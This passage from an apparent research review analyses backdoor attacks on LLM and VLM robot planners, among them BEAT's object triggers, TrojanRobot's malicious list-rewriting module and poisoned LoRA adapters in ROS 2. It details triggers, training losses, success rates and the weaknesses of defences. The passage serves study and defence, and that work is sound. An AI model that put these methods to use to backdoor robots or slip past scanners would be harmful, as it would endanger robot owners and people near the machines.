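The ONION filter flagged only 2 of 20 poisoned prompts, because the trigger words in that test, such as "red" and "yellow", are normal in a request about a picture. A detector for malicious Python code caught 5% of the flawed programs. Five experienced Python developers caught none of 20, because the programs were logically correct and the harmful part was inside a function whose source they could not read. When the researchers showed them the source, they caught 65%, taking about 15 minutes per program. Reviewing library functions along with the code that calls them would therefore help, though Liu and colleagues consider full access to the source often impractical.

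Adding up to eight clean examples to the prompt only reduced attack success from 95.2% to 80.6%. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) argue that changing or filtering the context easily removes this kind of attack. That should be true if the owner throws out all the supplied examples and writes new ones, because the model itself is clean. It's less true if some poisoned examples remain. In one test, an automatic tool selected the most relevant examples for each request. Many of the selected examples were poisoned, and the attack still succeeded 87.6% of the time.

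The best defence was a program that monitored the vehicle's behaviour, estimated driving risk and stopped the JetBot when the risk was high. It cut attack success from 95% to 25% but lowered clean performance by 10 points. It works without information about the trigger, but it can only stop actions that look like dangerous driving.

### BEAT: a household object in view

In BALD, a physical object could trigger the planner only through a written description. Some newer agents instead give the camera image directly to a VLM. *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) planted backdoors in such agents. As in BALD, the attacker fine-tunes a model and publishes it.

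The agent works in a simulated home. At each step it receives the user's instruction, the current image and a written record of its earlier actions, and chooses one action, such as moving to the fridge or grasping an object. In the OmniGibson simulator, the trigger was a kitchen knife, and the attacker wanted the agent to pick it up and put it on the sofa. In EB-ALFRED, a benchmark in a different simulator, the trigger was a vase, which the attacker wanted the agent to pick up and drop on the floor. Successful attacks took nine steps on average, so the agent had to keep pursuing the attacker's goal after the trigger first appeared.

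An object used as a trigger looks different from one image to the next, whereas a trigger word is always the same string of tokens. A knife may fill much of the picture or only a few pixels, it may be half hidden behind a bowl, and its apparent shape and brightness change as the robot moves around it. The model has to recognise the knife in all these views and behave normally in every scene without one.

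Ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of clean and malicious demonstrations did a poor job of linking each attack to its trigger object. The model InternVL3-8B began the vase attack in 81% of the EB-ALFRED tests without a vase. Qwen2-VL-7B carried out the knife attack in fewer than half of the tests with a knife.

### What the paired scenes add

Zhan and colleagues therefore added a second stage of training, which they call contrastive trigger learning. They take a demonstration up to the moment when the knife first comes into view, then replay the same actions in the same room with the knife removed. The two resulting images have identical histories and differ only in the knife. They then train the model to prefer the first step of the attack over the ordinary action when the knife is present, and the reverse when it is absent.

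Let $h$ be the instruction and history, $v$ the current image, $a^{+}$ the action that training should favour and $a^{-}$ the other one. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen copy from the end of the first stage, and $s$ for the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The main part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log s\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^{+}\mid h,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^{+}\mid h,v)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^{-}\mid h,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^{-}\mid h,v)}\right).$$

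The loss falls when the model makes $a^{+}$ more likely, and $a^{-}$ less likely, than the frozen copy does. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly a change in these probabilities affects the loss. The two images in a pair share the same $h$ but swap $a^{+}$ and $a^{-}$, so the model can do well on both only by using the knife, the one thing that differs between them. Another term in the loss keeps the probability of $a^{+}$ itself high, so that the model doesn't lose its general skill.

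Both stages are necessary. When trained only on the paired scenes, Qwen2-VL recognised the knife almost perfectly but completed only 3% to 4% of its ordinary tasks and often failed to finish the attack. The agent learns how to carry out tasks, including the attack, from the demonstrations, and it learns when to switch to the attack from the pairs.

### What the reported figures measure

In the table, each arrow goes from the result of ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed data to the result of the full BEAT method. The last column compares a model fine-tuned on clean data with BEAT.

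| Model and simulator | Attack success | False triggering | Activation score (F1) | Clean success: clean model / BEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, OmniGibson | 47.6% → 77.9% | 7% → 0% | 0.713 → 0.923 | 17% / 18% |
| Qwen2-VL, EB-ALFRED | 40.2% → 59.2% | 22.5% → 0% | 0.667 → 0.721 | 32% / 34% |
| InternVL3, OmniGibson | 46.5% → 74.1% | 50% → 0% | 0.562 → 0.951 | 19% / 23% |
| InternVL3, EB-ALFRED | 69.0% → 80.8% | 81.3% → 0% | 0.655 → 0.872 | 24% / 26% |

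The abstract of *BEAT* reports attack success of "up to 80%", which is the InternVL3 result on EB-ALFRED. A test counts as a success if the vase was present and the simulator ended in the state the attacker wanted, so the figure measures the whole attack, not just its first step.

The other headline figure, an improvement of up to 39% in "activation accuracy", is a rise in the F1 score from 0.562 to 0.951, or 39 points on a 100-point scale. F1 combines the share of the agent's activations that were correct with the share of triggers it responded to, so it measures only whether the agent started the attack at the right moment. In the same comparison, the rate of completed attacks rose by about 28 points.

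The last column shows that even the best agent completed only about a third of its ordinary tasks. InternVL3 on EB-ALFRED was three times as likely to complete the attack as a task its user had requested. This is less surprising given that the attack was always the same short job, while the ordinary tasks varied. A buyer might still choose the backdoored model, because the two open models completed only 0% to 1% of the tasks without fine-tuning.

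GPT-4o was harder to backdoor. Zhan and colleagues' first attempts through OpenAI's fine-tuning service produced no successful attacks, which they attribute to the model's safety training. After more fine-tuning, the attack succeeded in 32.4% of OmniGibson tests and 55.8% of EB-ALFRED tests. They could not use the paired scenes for GPT-4o because the service did not offer that type of training with images.

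### Defences against BEAT

An instruction in the system prompt to avoid harmful actions reduced attack success on Qwen2-VL from 77.9% to 64.7%. Zhan and colleagues also searched the model's internal activity for a cluster of malicious actions. This detected 45% of the malicious actions and wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless ones, which is little better than guessing.

However, clean fine-tuning removed the backdoor, reducing attack success to 0% after a small number of training steps. The researchers call this defense impractical for many users because it can take as much computing as fine-tuning a full VLM. That is hard to reconcile with the small number of steps, and a company adapting a model to its own robot may do such training anyway. The phrase backdoor in BALD survived clean fine-tuning in more than half of cases, but the two experiments used different models, data and triggers,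 so they don't show that backdoors triggered by objects are generally easier to remove than those triggered by words.

As in BALD, the agent's reasoning mentions a made-up rule when the backdoor activates. The researchers used this text to count false activations, but did not test whether it could be used to detect the attack.

### What the simulators leave untested

BALD hardly tested whether the trigger would be recognized in camera images. HighwayEnv supplies exact distances and speeds as text. For the street tests of the scene attack, an LLM wrote the bin into descriptions of existing scenes. When GPT-4 described simulated pictures to produce training data, Jiao and colleagues instructed it to mention a bin even if it could not find one. A description of a real camera image might leave out the bin or call it a "container", and the attack might then fail.

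BEAT used images, but in OmniGibson the simulator drew a labelled box around each relevant object, including the knife, which makes the trigger much easier to find. EB-ALFRED had no boxes, and most failures there occurred because the agent never reacted to a small or partly hidden vase. The backdoor also worked in unfamiliar places. When knives appeared in simulated bathrooms, gardens and garages, the agent began the attack 92.3% of the time. But Huang and colleagues note that real lighting and camera angles remain a problem for visual triggers in general, and the two failed runs with the test vehicle are a small example.

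The simulators also simplify movement. A command such as "grab" either works or returns an error, while a real gripper can drop the knife or knock over the vase. Such mistakes would make attacks fail more often, but they could also make a failed attack dangerous in ways that the success rate doesn't measure. The tests of BALD and BEAT also didn't include the separate safety systems that a real car or robot may have, such as automatic braking.

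There is some evidence that a backdoored planner can control a real robot. Al Nahian and colleagues hid trigger words in a small set of trained parameters that steer an LLM planner, leaving the LLM unchanged. They demonstrated the malicious behaviour on a mobile robot with an arm in their laboratory. However, their triggers were words, and a planner that attacks when it detects a real household object has not yet been tested physically.

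## TrojanRobot: a malicious module inside a robot arm's software

In the TrojanRobot experiments, real household objects triggered a backdoor in the software of a physical robot arm. Wang and colleagues left the planner clean and put the hidden rule in an extra model inserted between the planner and the vision model. They call this "module poisoning" to distinguish it from poisoning a model's training data.

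### Why they did not poison training data

Many robot builders use a commercial model such as GPT-4-turbo, and an attacker has no access to its training data. Wang and colleagues give this as one reason for a new kind of attack. They add that vision models differ too much for one poisoning method to suit them all. Some robots find objects with a general VLM, and others use an open-vocabulary detector, which draws a box around whatever a short text names. They also object that poisoning one model doesn't use the text that modules pass to one another.

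The researchers' conclusion that data poisoning is "not applicable" to modular robots is too strong. Their argument about access is sound for robots that rely entirely on commercial models, but two of the four vision models in the arm tests, OWLv2 and MiniGPT-v2, are open. An attacker could publish a backdoored copy of either and wait for someone to download it, as BALD and BEAT assume for planners. The point about text between modules shows an opportunity that data poisoning misses, but it doesn't show that data poisoning would fail.

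### What the attacker controls

Wang and colleagues assume that the victim pays a dishonest service provider to build the whole control system. The attacker has to know the format of the data that passes between modules, supply a model of their own, and connect it to the rest of the system. Someone then has to put the trigger object in view of the robot's camera. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the weights or training data of the robot's other models.

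In this threat model, the attacker also can't change or replace the planner, the vision model, the library of movement functions or the program that runs the arm. The restriction is strange, since a contractor who can insert a module could presumably edit the movement functions too. But it makes the experiment more informative, because the result shows that a robot can have a backdoor even when all its original parts are genuine. An owner who compared those parts with the supplier's copies would find nothing wrong.

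The assumption also limits who is at risk. A factory that hires a contractor to set up its robot arms is exposed, but a company that writes its own control software is exposed only if it installs a package from an untrustworthy source.

### From the planner to the arm

Take the command "Put rubbish in bin". With the malicious module installed, the robot handles it as follows:

1. The planner, GPT-4-turbo, breaks the command into movements and writes a text for the vision model that names the objects to find.
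2. Another LLM extracts the names from this text as a list: rubbish, bin.
3. The malicious module receives the list and the current camera image. If the trigger isn't in the image, it returns the same list. If the trigger is there, it returns an altered one.
4. The LLM from step 2 writes the returned names back into the planner's text, in the order of the list.
5. The vision model receives this text with the original image and returns the positions of the objects. The arm then makes the planned movements at those positions.

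Steps 2 and 4 let the attack work with many vision models. Each model may need its text in a different form, but a list of object names has the same form for all of them. The attack does not change the planned movements, so the arm still grasps, moves and releases in the usual order, but in the wrong places.

Let $v=(v_1,\dots,v_k)$ be the list of objects and $I$ the camera image. The module $m$ should then satisfy

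$$m(v,I)=\begin{cases}v & \text{if the trigger is not in } I,\\ g(v) & \text{if it is,}\end{cases}$$

where $g$ is the change that the attacker has chosen. A module that copies the list perfectly has no effect on ordinary work, apart from a short delay. This gives the attacker an advantage over one who retrains a robot's planner, because retraining can make the planner worse at its normal tasks.

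### One command, three effects

Wang and colleagues built three versions of $g$, which they call permutation (swap), stagnation (no movement) and intentional (substitution) attacks. The table shows what each does to the rubbish command.

| Effect | Trigger in the main tests | List after the change | What the arm tries to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Blue block | bin, rubbish | Put the bin in the rubbish |
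| No movement | Textured pen | rubbish, rubbish | Put the rubbish where the rubbish already is |
| Substitution | Yellow CD | rubbish, person in white | Take the rubbish to a person dressed in white |

The swap moves the last name to the front, so $g(v)=(v_k,v_1,\dots,v_{k-1})$. With two objects this exchanges them, but commands with more objects can stop making sense. One test command was to move a square block to the weighing scales and then place the block on the table. After the swap, the arm is told to move the table to the block and then place the scales on the block.

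The no-movement attack replaces every other name with the first, so $g(v)=(v_1,\dots,v_1)$. The objects should then stay in place, although the arm may still move.

Substitution, the most dangerous of the three, replaces the last name with a target $t$ that the attacker chose beforehand, so $g(v)=(v_1,\dots,v_{k-1},t)$. Given another test command, "Move the knife to the bin", the arm tries to take the knife to the person instead if the yellow CD is in view.

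The swapping and no-movement attacks require at least two objects, because the module carries them out by reordering the list of objects or repeating the first name in it. Four of the 18 test commands name only one object (turning off a light, opening a bottle cap, pushing a button and taking off a lid), so each attack could succeed on at most 14 commands, or 78%.

### A fine-tuned module and a prompted one

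The researchers' first design, "vanilla", used a small open VLM named moondream2. They photographed each scene once with a yellow CD and once without, for a total of 270 images. They paired each image with a list of two objects and fine-tuned the model to reverse the list when the CD was present and copy it unchanged otherwise. This module could only perform one attack, swapping the two objects.

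In a test with new photographs and new object lists, the module reversed the list in only 38% of cases when the CD was present, though it copied the list correctly in 98% of cases without the CD. New lists lowered its accuracy more than new photographs did. The training data contained only four different lists, so the module had probably partly memorised those lists and their reversed versions instead of learning to reverse any list.

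The later design, "prime", replaces the small model with GPT-4o and needs no training. A hidden system prompt describes the trigger object and how to edit the list if that object is in the picture. The attacker can change the trigger or the effect just by rewriting the prompt. On photographs from the arm's own camera, GPT-4o produced the attacker's list in all cases for substitution and in 78% for each of the other two effects, which is the highest rate possible. The fine-tuned module's rate was 31%.

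The prompt looks harmless because GPT-4o only has to check a picture for an object and edit a list of words. Refusal training is therefore unlikely to make the model refuse, even if the edited list pairs a knife with a person.

On the other hand, the attacker depends on a model that somebody else runs. During the simulator tests, Wang and colleagues had to replace GPT-4-turbo as the planner because it no longer worked well enough, and they suspected that OpenAI or the reseller had updated it. An update to GPT-4o could disable the malicious module in the same way. The module also has to send camera images to an outside service, and this traffic might reveal it.

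The researchers chose GPT-4o after comparing it with four other general models, including Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also compared five trigger objects, and none was best for all three effects. These comparisons used the same 18 object lists as the arm tests, so the researchers had already tuned the attack for those commands before testing it on the arm. All five models are now old, and a newer one might recognise the trigger more reliably.

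Wang and colleagues first posted the paper in November 2024 and revised it in December 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. According to the January 2025 revision, the comparison of models and triggers dates from that month, so the 2024 versions can't have contained the main results for the prompted module. The September revision expanded the defence tests.

### Results on the real arm

The researchers tested the attack on a UR3e arm with its own camera, using the 18 everyday commands. They took ten of the commands from the tasks of VoxPoser, the system for simulated arms that Liu and colleagues also attacked, and wrote the other eight. They repeated the tests three times with each of four vision models: the detector OWLv2, the open VLM MiniGPT-v2, and two releases of the commercial model Qwen-VL-Max. They counted an attack as successful if the arm carried out the attacker's action when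 the trigger was present.

| Vision model | Normal tasks completed, no attack | Fine-tuned module: swap | Prompted module: swap | Prompted module: no movement | Prompted module: substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 35% | 15% | 17% | 33% | 19% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 31% | 9% | 24% | 43% | 0% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 89% | 19% | 50% | 72% | 83% |
| Qwen-VL-Max-latest | 80% | 24% | 48% | 74% | 76% |
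| Average | 59% | 17% | 35% | 56% | 44% |

Results varied widely between vision models, which the averages don't show. With the two Qwen models, the substitution attack succeeded almost as often as the arm completed its normal tasks. With OWLv2 and MiniGPT-v2, the arm failed at about two-thirds of its normal tasks and was no better at carrying out the attacker's. Poor vision in effect protected these robots, so replacing the vision model with a better one would make the robot more useful but probably also make the attack more reliable.

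MiniGPT-v2 did not complete the substitution in any of the three runs, most likely because it couldn't locate the new target from the description of a person dressed in white. The malicious module was probably not at fault, because GPT-4o always produced the right list for this attack in the separate test on photographs. MiniGPT-v2 also found objects well enough for the other two attacks to work sometimes.

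The swap attack did worse than the no-movement attack with every vision model, although GPT-4o had altered the lists equally often for both in the photograph test. One reason may be that many swapped commands are physically absurd. For example, "Push the red block to the table" becomes "Push the table to the red block", which a small arm can't do.

The no-movement figures are harder to interpret because a robot that can't find an object also leaves it in place. With MiniGPT-v2, this attack succeeded in 43% of trials, but the arm completed only 31% of its normal tasks. The results don't include how often objects stayed in place without a trigger, so ordinary failures may account for part of the 56% average.

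The fine-tuned module's 17% may also make it look slightly better than it is. Four of the 18 commands used exactly the object pairs from its training data, and it would probably do worse on a completely new set.

### Would the owner notice?

Wang and colleagues report no significant decline in normal work with a malicious module installed. The arm completed an average of 59% of its normal tasks without any module, 53% with the fine-tuned module, 50% with the module prompted to swap, and 59% with each of the other two. The swap module lowered success more with the better vision models, from 89% to 72% with one and from 80% to 69% with the other. The larger drop amounts to three tasks in 18, which an owner could notice if they had tested the arm before and after. But in this scenario, the contractor delivers the robot with the module already inside, so the owner has no earlier result to compare.

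The figures for no movement and substitution match those of the unmodified arm for every vision model, including the standard deviations. New trials on a real arm would be unlikely to match so exactly. The researchers may have reused the earlier results, reasoning that an unchanged list leads to unchanged movements. That would be reasonable if the module always copied the list correctly, but reused figures would not be a separate measurement of the attacked robot.

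### Cameras and mistaken triggers

The researchers trained the first module on photographs from a phone, and it did worse with pictures from the cameras on robot arms. In the test with new photographs and new lists, it reversed the list in 38% of cases with photographs from the phone, 32% with those from the UR3e's camera and 22% with those from the camera on the smaller myCobot arm. Each run used only 20 pictures with the trigger, so the gap between the phone and the UR3e is little more than one picture.

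The UR3e's camera looks down at the table, while a person with a phone can take a picture from any side. The viewing angle may therefore explain some of the difference, and these figures can't separate its effect from that of the camera itself. Angle is a plausible problem for a CD in particular, because a CD looks like a bright disc from above but a thin line from the edge.

GPT-4o worked well with the arm's camera, but Wang and colleagues found that it sometimes mistook a blue bin or a blue umbrella for the blue block. They had made the descriptions specific to prevent this, for example by writing "yellow CD" instead of "CD", but GPT-4o tended to match objects by colour. Such mistakes would make the arm swap objects with no trigger present, and they probably explain why the swap module reduced normal performance. However, the module never altered a list without the trigger in the separate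 test on photographs of the 18 scenes, which doesn't fit this explanation.

The vision model can also confuse the trigger with an object in the task. If the owner says "Stack the square block on top of the car" while the blue trigger block is in view, the model may select the trigger as the block to stack. The arm would then pick it up, which could spoil the attack.

An attacker thus has to choose between an object that looks like many others and one that stands out. A blue block attracts little attention in a workshop but leads to false alarms. A yellow CD is rarely confused with anything else, but CDs are now uncommon on workbenches, so someone may wonder why it is there or put it away. Wang and colleagues describe their triggers as stealthy because they are common objects, though they did not test whether people near the robot noticed them. *State Backdoor* argues instead that conspicuous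 physical triggers make an attack easy to detect and less practical in the real world.

### Why the simulator results were higher

In simulators, the prompted module succeeded in 86% of swap attacks, 86% of no-movement attacks and 90% of substitution attacks. These rates were higher than on the real arm, probably mainly because the simulated robots already know where every object is. They have no vision model, so the researchers placed the malicious module directly between the planner and the movement functions. This removed the step that seems to have stopped many of the attacks on the real arm.

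These averages also include one system, Visual Programming, that was tested without a robot, on editing images and labelling objects in them. The other three systems were Code as Policies, VoxPoser and ProgPrompt. The researchers also used GPT-4-turbo as the planner for the runs without an attack and a Qwen model for the runs with one, so the simulator results can't show exactly how much the module changed normal performance.

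Wang and colleagues claim a better average than the contextual attack by Liu and colleagues, which scored 85%. They copied that figure from the earlier paper, and it covers only three of the four systems. On those three systems, the prompted module averages 84% for the swap, 85% for no movement and 88% for substitution. The two methods are therefore about equally effective in simulation.

### Defences

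The January 2025 revision tested four ways of altering the camera image before the malicious module receives it: JPEG compression, random noise, blurring and slight warping. Earlier researchers had found that such changes can disrupt backdoors in image models, where the trigger may be a delicate pattern of pixels.

The four defences made almost no difference against TrojanRobot. When the trigger was present, the modules gave the attacker's list in 72% of cases on average without a defence, and in 69% to 72% with one. Warping had the largest effect, lowering the substitution module's rate from 100% to 91%. All four defences slightly raised the fine-tuned module's rate.

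This isn't surprising, since a CD is still recognizable in a slightly blurred picture. A blur strong enough to hide the CD would probably also hide the objects the robot has to pick up. The tests measured only the list the module produced, so they don't show what the arm would have done.

The September 2025 revision brought the number of defences to six. One addition was fine-tuning on only 10% of the clean test data, which is too little to show whether fine-tuning could work in general. Fine-tuning makes sense only against the first design, where the hidden rule is in the module's weights. The later design uses the standard GPT-4o and puts the rule in a prompt that the module sends with each request.

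A more promising defence would be to compare the object names that leave the planner with those that reach the vision model. If the planner wrote "rubbish, bin" and the vision model received "rubbish, person", something has changed the text in between. The owner could run this check without knowing the trigger, and it should expose all three effects. However, the dishonest contractor built the system and could falsify a check they supplied, so the owner would need an independent way to see both texts. If the planner and the vision model are both commercial services and the owner holds the accounts, their request logs might be enough.

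### Was it the first physical attack?

Wang and colleagues call TrojanRobot the first physical-world backdoor attack on robotic policies that use VLMs. They state that neither BALD nor the contextual attack had triggered a backdoor outside a simulator. This appears to be wrong, because Liu and colleagues report physical trials of the contextual attack on a JetBot and a full-size test vehicle.

The earlier paper *Physical Backdoor Attack Can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) presents BadVLMDriver, an attack in which an ordinary object such as a red balloon makes a car's VLM choose a dangerous action, like sudden acceleration. The paper describes this as the first backdoor attack on VLMs for autonomous driving that someone could launch in practice with physical objects. Wang and colleagues cite the paper but leave it out of their comparison of attacks on robots.

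TrojanRobot may well be the first backdoor triggered by physical objects on a real robot arm with an LLM planner and a separate vision model. The contextual attack used only simulated arms, and BALD did not use an arm.

### A backdoored model or tampered software?

The fine-tuned module contains a model backdoor in the usual sense, because training changed its weights so that it responds to a CD. But the robot does not need this module to do its work. In the prompted version, the malicious part is a written instruction and the code that connects GPT-4o to the other modules, and no model has altered weights.

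An attacker could get the same result with older technology. An ordinary object detector could look for the CD, and a few lines of code could replace one word with another when the detector found it. GPT-4o can recognise an object from a description, so the attacker doesn't have to train a detector. But the attack works because of the module's position in the software, where any program could rewrite the text.

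TrojanRobot is therefore more accurately described as tampered software that uses a model. The robot as a whole still has a backdoor, since it works normally until the trigger appears and then does what the attacker chose. The distinction matters mainly for repair. The owner can remove the module and reconnect the planner to the vision model, neither of which contains a hidden rule. A review of the software and its network connections could find the module, but searching those two models for a backdoor would not.

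TrojanRobot's experiments provide little evidence about how easily a robot's own model can learn a hidden rule, or whether that rule would survive further training. BEAT had to teach a model both to recognise a knife and to carry out a new series of actions, while TrojanRobot used a planner, a vision model and an arm that already worked.

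## A poisoned adapter from an open repository: the ROS 2 experiment

The attacker in the TrojanRobot experiments had to be the contractor who built the robot's software, but an attacker without a contract can publish a file online and wait for robot builders to download it. In *From Prompt to Physical Action*, Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) tested this with a poisoned adapter, a small file of added weights that customises an LLM. When the user's instruction contained a certain phrase, a small wheeled robot usually turned left, whatever the user had asked for.

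### Where robot builders get models and data

Many robot builders download models and datasets from the sharing site Hugging Face. *Hugging Face 开源生态报告：机器人数据集热度跃居第二* (杨, 2026) reports that the site held over 3 million public models and 1 million datasets in December 2026. The number of robot datasets had grown fifteenfold in a year, partly because thousands of people were recording their own robots and uploading the recordings.

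Hugging Face also runs LeRobot, an open-source library for training robots and sharing the trained models. In *LeRobot*, Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026) counted more than 16,000 datasets in the library's format by September 2025, from over 2,200 contributors. More than half of the datasets came from two types of robot arm that cost about €225, so many of the contributors are probably hobbyists or small laboratories.

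Other people use this material. Hugging Face (2026) counted 26,991 robot datasets in 2025, up from 1,145 in 2024, and AI World notes that these figures include only datasets with at least 200 downloads. Base models are shared in the same way. In July 2026, NVIDIA announced that LeRobot users could fine-tune its GR00T 1.7, a VLA for humanoid robots. MolmoAct 2, a robot model from the research institute Ai2, and its datasets passed 400,000 downloads in just over three weeks. Automated systems inflate download counts, so the number of people downloading the material is smaller than these counts.

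An unknown attacker would still struggle to find victims. According to Hugging Face, the 200 most popular models account for almost half of all downloads, and about half of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads each. But independent developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, and many of them adapt and republish other people's models. A builder who downloads a converted or customised copy of a well-known model may therefore be trusting a developer they don't know.

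Nobody has to check a robot dataset for hidden behaviour before it goes online. Hugging Face's *Releasing physical AI data & models* (2026), a guide for companies that publish with the LeRobot team, promises a review of the file structure, data format, documentation and metadata, but doesn't mention checking for poisoned recordings. The guide also advises contributors to phrase each task as a person would say it, because the phrase goes into the prompt of every policy trained on the data. Contributors therefore choose the words that a robot learns to associate with each movement.

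### What scanning a file can show

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that the site scans every file for malicious code each time someone changes a repository, and that outside security companies provide further scans. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that some model formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code when a user opens the file. An attacker can use such a file to take over the computer, whatever the model inside it does.

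Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, looked for these attacks with ModelShield, a program that loads a model in an isolated process, gives it an artificial input and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three platforms in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One opened a connection through which an attacker could control the victim's computer. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads when they detected it. Four existing scanners each caught between 29% and 93% of the 41 models.

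These results show that attackers already use the platform and that people download their files. But a poisoned robot adapter would probably pass the same test, because its harmful output is an ordinary robot command that requires no suspicious request to the operating system, and an artificial input is unlikely to contain the trigger. Safer file formats such as SafeTensors, which stores only a model's weights and can't run code, don't help either, because this kind of backdoor consists entirely of weights.

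Neither this scan nor the robot experiments by Jiao, Liu, Zhan, Wang and their colleagues document a backdoored robot model found outside research. The evidence for a real threat is therefore indirect. Attackers do upload malicious model files, and researchers can build robot backdoors that someone could share the same way. The lack of known cases is only weakly reassuring, because the scanners in use would not detect a backdoored robot model.

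### How few documents can poison an LLM

An attacker might also plant poisoned text on public websites and let a developer collect it as training data. Earlier studies of this attack assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 LLMs from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data.

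Each poisoned document contained normal text, a trigger and then random gibberish. A successful backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and considered an increase of more than 50 a clear success. With 250 documents the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

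The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor both. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

The experiment by Souly and colleagues has limited bearing on robots, because their backdoor makes the model write gibberish, which is not a valid robot command. In a system like the one Xie and Wei-Kocsis built, the robot acts only on output in a fixed format, so this backdoor would at most stop it from obeying. To make the robot do something harmful, the attacker needs the model to write a correctly formatted command with the wrong content. Souly and colleagues also did not test camera images or recorded movements.

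They did test two behaviours that were more specific. In one experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. This is the closest of their experiments to the robot attack, since Xie and Wei-Kocsis also fine-tuned their models, one of which was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

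### What an adapter changes

At many points in an LLM, the model multiplies its input by a large table of numbers, the weight matrix $W$. Full fine-tuning changes $W$ itself. LoRA, the usual method of making an adapter, leaves $W$ as it is and trains two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$. The customised model then uses

$$W' = W + BA.$$

Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. An adapter therefore takes few resources to train and is easy to share.

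It also means that a robot's model can come from two suppliers. A builder may download $W$ from a well-known company and $BA$ from a stranger. Confirming that the company's model is genuine would not reveal a backdoor in the adapter. A builder who suspects the adapter can remove it and get the original model back, unless someone has already added $BA$ to $W$ and published only the result. A backdoor in the base model is harder to remove, and some can survive fine-tuning.

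In Xie and Wei-Kocsis's threat model, the attacker trains the adapter on poisoned examples and publishes it, and a robot builder installs it without knowing it is poisoned. The attacker can't change the user's instructions or the robot's other software, and has no access to the robot once it is running.

### From an instruction to the wheels

The robot runs on ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System. Despite its name, ROS 2 is middleware, software that lets the separate programs on a robot exchange messages. The test system has three such programs:

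1. The interaction program receives the user's typed or spoken request and passes it to the LLM program.
2. The LLM program sends the request to a model on a local computer. The model returns a command in JSON, a text format with named fields. The fields give the forward speed, the turning speed and the duration.
3. The control program reads these values, puts them in a standard ROS 2 message and sends it to the wheels.

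The robot can move forward or backward and turn left or right. This chain has no camera, and the LLM's only information about the situation is what the user has written or said.

The control program checks the format of a command, but it cannot check whether the command matches the user's request. If the user says "forward" and the LLM returns a valid command to turn left, the robot turns left. ROS 2 can authenticate programs and encrypt their messages. Neither feature would stop this attack, because the command comes from a program that has permission to send it.

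The researchers made poisoned adapters for four LLMs with seven to nine billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral and a version of DeepSeek-R1. They tested the system in Turtlesim, a simple simulator in which a turtle moves around the screen, and on a small Yahboom robot car.

### Poisoning the wording or the command

Xie and Wei-Kocsis planted the backdoor in two ways. In what they call reasoning-level poisoning, the examples taught the model to answer in words, such as "Move forward", but to write "Turn left" when the trigger phrase appeared. In structured-output poisoning, the examples taught it to answer with the JSON command itself, and to give the command for a left turn when the trigger phrase appeared.

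Only the structured version worked well. In the other version, the trigger changed the model's wording, but the software then prompted the model again for the JSON command. The model wrote the command that matched the user's original request, and the robot did what the user wanted. The researchers report that the attack "does not reliably propagate" from the wording to the command, but they give no success rate.

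They conclude that a backdoor has to match the format that the robot executes. This is plausible for their system, but the experiment doesn't show exactly why the first version failed. The model could still read the user's request when it wrote the JSON command, so it may have ignored its earlier mistake. Or it may never have learned to connect the trigger with JSON commands, because the poisoned examples contained none.

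In other systems, altered wording changes the robot's actions more readily. In TrojanRobot, changing the object names before they reached the vision model misdirected the arm, since the vision model had no other source for those names. In BALD, the planner wrote its reasoning and its decision in a single answer, and the attacker trained it on both. The effect of altered wording therefore seems to depend on what information the next stage receives. Giving the final stage the user's original request might protect a robot from some attacks on its planner, though Xie and Wei-Kocsis did not test this as a defence.

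An attacker would probably have little trouble matching the command format, because published frameworks such as ROS-LLM and ROSGPT standardise the commands that LLMs send to robots. The attacker could train an adapter for one framework's format and advertise it to that framework's users.

### What the results measure

The table gives the averages for structured-output poisoning. The last column shows the results when a second LLM checks each command before the robot carries it out.

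| | Clean system | Poisoned adapter | Poisoned adapter with a second LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | Not applicable | About 83% | About 20% |
| Clean accuracy | Near 100% | Over 93% | About the same as without the check |
| Delay from request to movement | Under 1 second | Under 1 second | 8–9 seconds |

An attack counted as successful if the robot turned left when the request contained the trigger phrase and asked for a different movement. Clean accuracy is the share of requests without the trigger that led to the correct movement. The delay figures exclude the DeepSeek model because its speed varied too much after fine-tuning.

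A model that chose among the four movements at random would turn left about a quarter of the time, so 83% is far above chance. But Xie and Wei-Kocsis don't report how many requests they tested, so readers can't judge how precise the figure is. They also report a single average for the simulator and the real car combined.

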